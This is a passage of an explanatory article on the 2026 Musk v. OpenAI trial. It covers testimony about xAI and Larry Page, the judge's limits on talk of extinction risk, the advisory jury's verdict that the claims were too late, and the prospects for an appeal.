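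The defence questioned whether Musk lived by the lesson he said he had learned. According to Axios, he conceded that xAI is a for-profit company but did not have to elaborate because SpaceX, which had recently acquired it, was in a "quiet period", when securities rules restrict what a company can say before it sells shares to the public.

Musk's side tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) counted that failure among his worst moments because it called into question his reputation as a saviour. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that on 29 April, after OpenAI's lawyers had brought up his opposition to state regulation of AI, the judge said his testimony might have "opened the door" to more questions about xAI. A party who raises a subject can lose the right to exclude the other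 side's evidence about it. Musk had spent much of the previous afternoon testifying about the dangers of AI, with the Page story at the centre, so his own testimony may have let in the questions about xAI.

Savitt also asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own by distillation, in which one AI model learns to imitate another. "Partly," Musk said, and he defended this as standard practice among AI companies. The answer reminded jurors that he was now in the same business as the people he was suing, though it did not bear on his gifts.

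Evidence that Musk had tried to buy OpenAI's assets had a similar effect. In 2025 he assembled a group of for-profit investors who offered $97.4 billion for them. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* lists the bid among the trial's ironies, since Musk was arguing that AGI was too dangerous to entrust to people who wanted to profit from it.

None of this shows what Musk wanted in 2015. He could have sincerely given money to a nonprofit, concluded that the plan had failed, and started a company in 2023 because he saw no other way to compete. The evidence from 2017 and 2018 damages his account more because it comes from the years when he was making the gifts.

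By 2017 the founders were arguing over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of a for-profit company, according to Law360. Altman told the jury on 12 May that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. The other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Altman, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk answered that he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment".

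Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from about nine years earlier, and he introduced Musk's answer with "something like". Musk may have been thinking aloud. But the dispute over control is documented independently of Altman's memory, because Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk in writing in September 2017 that he might become a dictator. Passing the laboratory from Musk to his children would also have been an odd remedy for Google's power, because even if Musk is right that he cares about humans, nobody could have known whether his heirs would.

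Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he cited Google as a reason not to make safety a priority. The jury also heard that Musk had called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that racing to build AGI could be unsafe.

If Brockman's account is accurate, it undermines the Page story more than anything about xAI does. Musk testified that Google was dangerous because its leader did not take safety seriously, so the world needed a laboratory that did. In Brockman's account, Google was so far ahead that a rival could not put safety first and still compete. Musk could have believed both, since someone who fears that a careless company will win will be tempted to move faster. But by then his fear of Google was pushing him towards the carelessness he had accused Page of.

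Musk had left the stand before Brockman and Altman testified, and reports of their testimony include no reply from him to the remark about his children or to Brockman's account of his departure. His only answer about control in their testimony came through Altman, who testified that Musk said he wanted it only at the start.

Musk's lawyers responded mainly by attacking the two witnesses. Molo called Altman a liar who had deceived his board, his co-founders and his staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a video deposition that Altman had sown distrust among senior executives, though she had still wanted him to remain chief executive. Molo attacked Brockman over his private journal, which discussed the best way to make a billion dollars. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

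### The limits on talk of extinction

Musk described Page's view of human extinction on the first afternoon of his testimony. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who testified as an expert for Musk, was not allowed to use the word "extinction". According to Local News Matters, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it would be prejudicial for him to tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humanity, and told Molo that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

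Judges can exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence about extinction risk had little value as proof here. The jury had to decide whether Musk's gifts had a specific purpose, whether OpenAI's leaders departed from it, and whether he sued in time. Knowing the probability of extinction would not have helped with any of these questions. The danger was that frightened jurors would punish OpenAI for building AI at all.

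The same reasoning explains why Musk could say more than Russell. Musk was describing why he had acted, and a person's fears can explain his conduct whether or not they are justified. Russell would have been telling the jury, as an expert, that the fear was justified.

Throughout the trial, each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety. Law360 reports that the judge repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on it or arguing about it at length. Some jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but she would not let the lawyers answer them. She said there might one day be a trial in federal court over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial."

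These limits probably hurt Musk more than OpenAI. His side had presented him as alarmed by a real danger, but its best-qualified witness could not confirm how large the danger was. That left jurors with Musk's anecdotes and film references. But the limits also protected him, because a full debate on safety would have brought in more evidence about xAI. With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers said it was ironic that Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space" he called too risky for one.

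### The verdict

The jury never had to decide whether the story was true. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the verdict form that the presiding juror signed on 18 May. The jurors ticked "yes" to Question 1, whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and to Question 3, whether it barred the claim for unjust enrichment. After those answers, the form's instructions were to skip the rest.

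They therefore made no finding on whether a trust existed or whether anyone broke it. They also did not decide two other defences. One was laches, the argument that Musk's unreasonable delay had harmed the defendants. The other was unclean hands, the argument that his own misconduct should bar him from relief. OpenAI based this on his efforts to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust depended on the main claim, so it failed too.

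Even a complete verdict would not have settled whether Musk's story was true, because the verdict form, as Chakraborty describes it, had no question about Page. A juror could have believed everything Musk said about Page and still found that his gifts were for general support, or thought he invented the conversation and still found, based on his emails to Altman, that a trust existed.

The dispute over timing was about which of OpenAI's three deals with Microsoft should have alerted Musk. He said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him. Molo called the third a "horse of a different color" because it gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. Law360 dates Musk's realisation to late 2022, while Local News Matters connects it with the third deal, in 2023. Either date would have made all three claims timely if he could not reasonably have known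 sooner.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly brought up a September 2020 tweet in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk posted it about 11 months before the cut-off date for the charitable trust claim and 14 months before the one for the claim against Microsoft. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline.

Musk's testimony about Page made his position on timing more awkward. His insistence that OpenAI was meant to be the opposite of Google, an open nonprofit free of investors, made it seem stranger that he saw no breach when OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. He answered that a small subsidiary was acceptable if it did not come to dominate the charity, but this made the purpose of his gifts less clear. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unknown whether any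 of them made this connection.

### The judge's decision and the appeal

The jury was only advisory, so the final decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted its finding at once, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims from the bench. She also promised a brief written ruling. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

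The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". He was right that she had the power to decide, but the nine jurors had unanimously reached the same conclusion, and she had said beforehand how she expected to treat their verdict.

Musk also said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and that the result would encourage people to loot charities. Nobody had ruled on the merits, and OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute this. Savitt said his clients were happy even though the verdict left open whether they had stayed true to the mission.

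The trial covered only three of Musk's claims. The judge had thrown out some of the others and Musk had dropped his fraud claims, but the rest were still pending in May, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. A party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, so Molo said he would ask the court for permission to appeal sooner.

The larger obstacle to an appeal is that the court treats the date when Musk knew, or should have known, of his claims as a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings on such questions. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have a hard time, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought successful challenges of this kind were very rare because the deadline is usually a clear rule.

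The jury's verdict was advisory. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own findings, so her written ruling matters more than the jury's verdict.

The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If Musk won there on timing, the purpose of his gifts would still be undecided, and he could testify about Larry Page before another jury.
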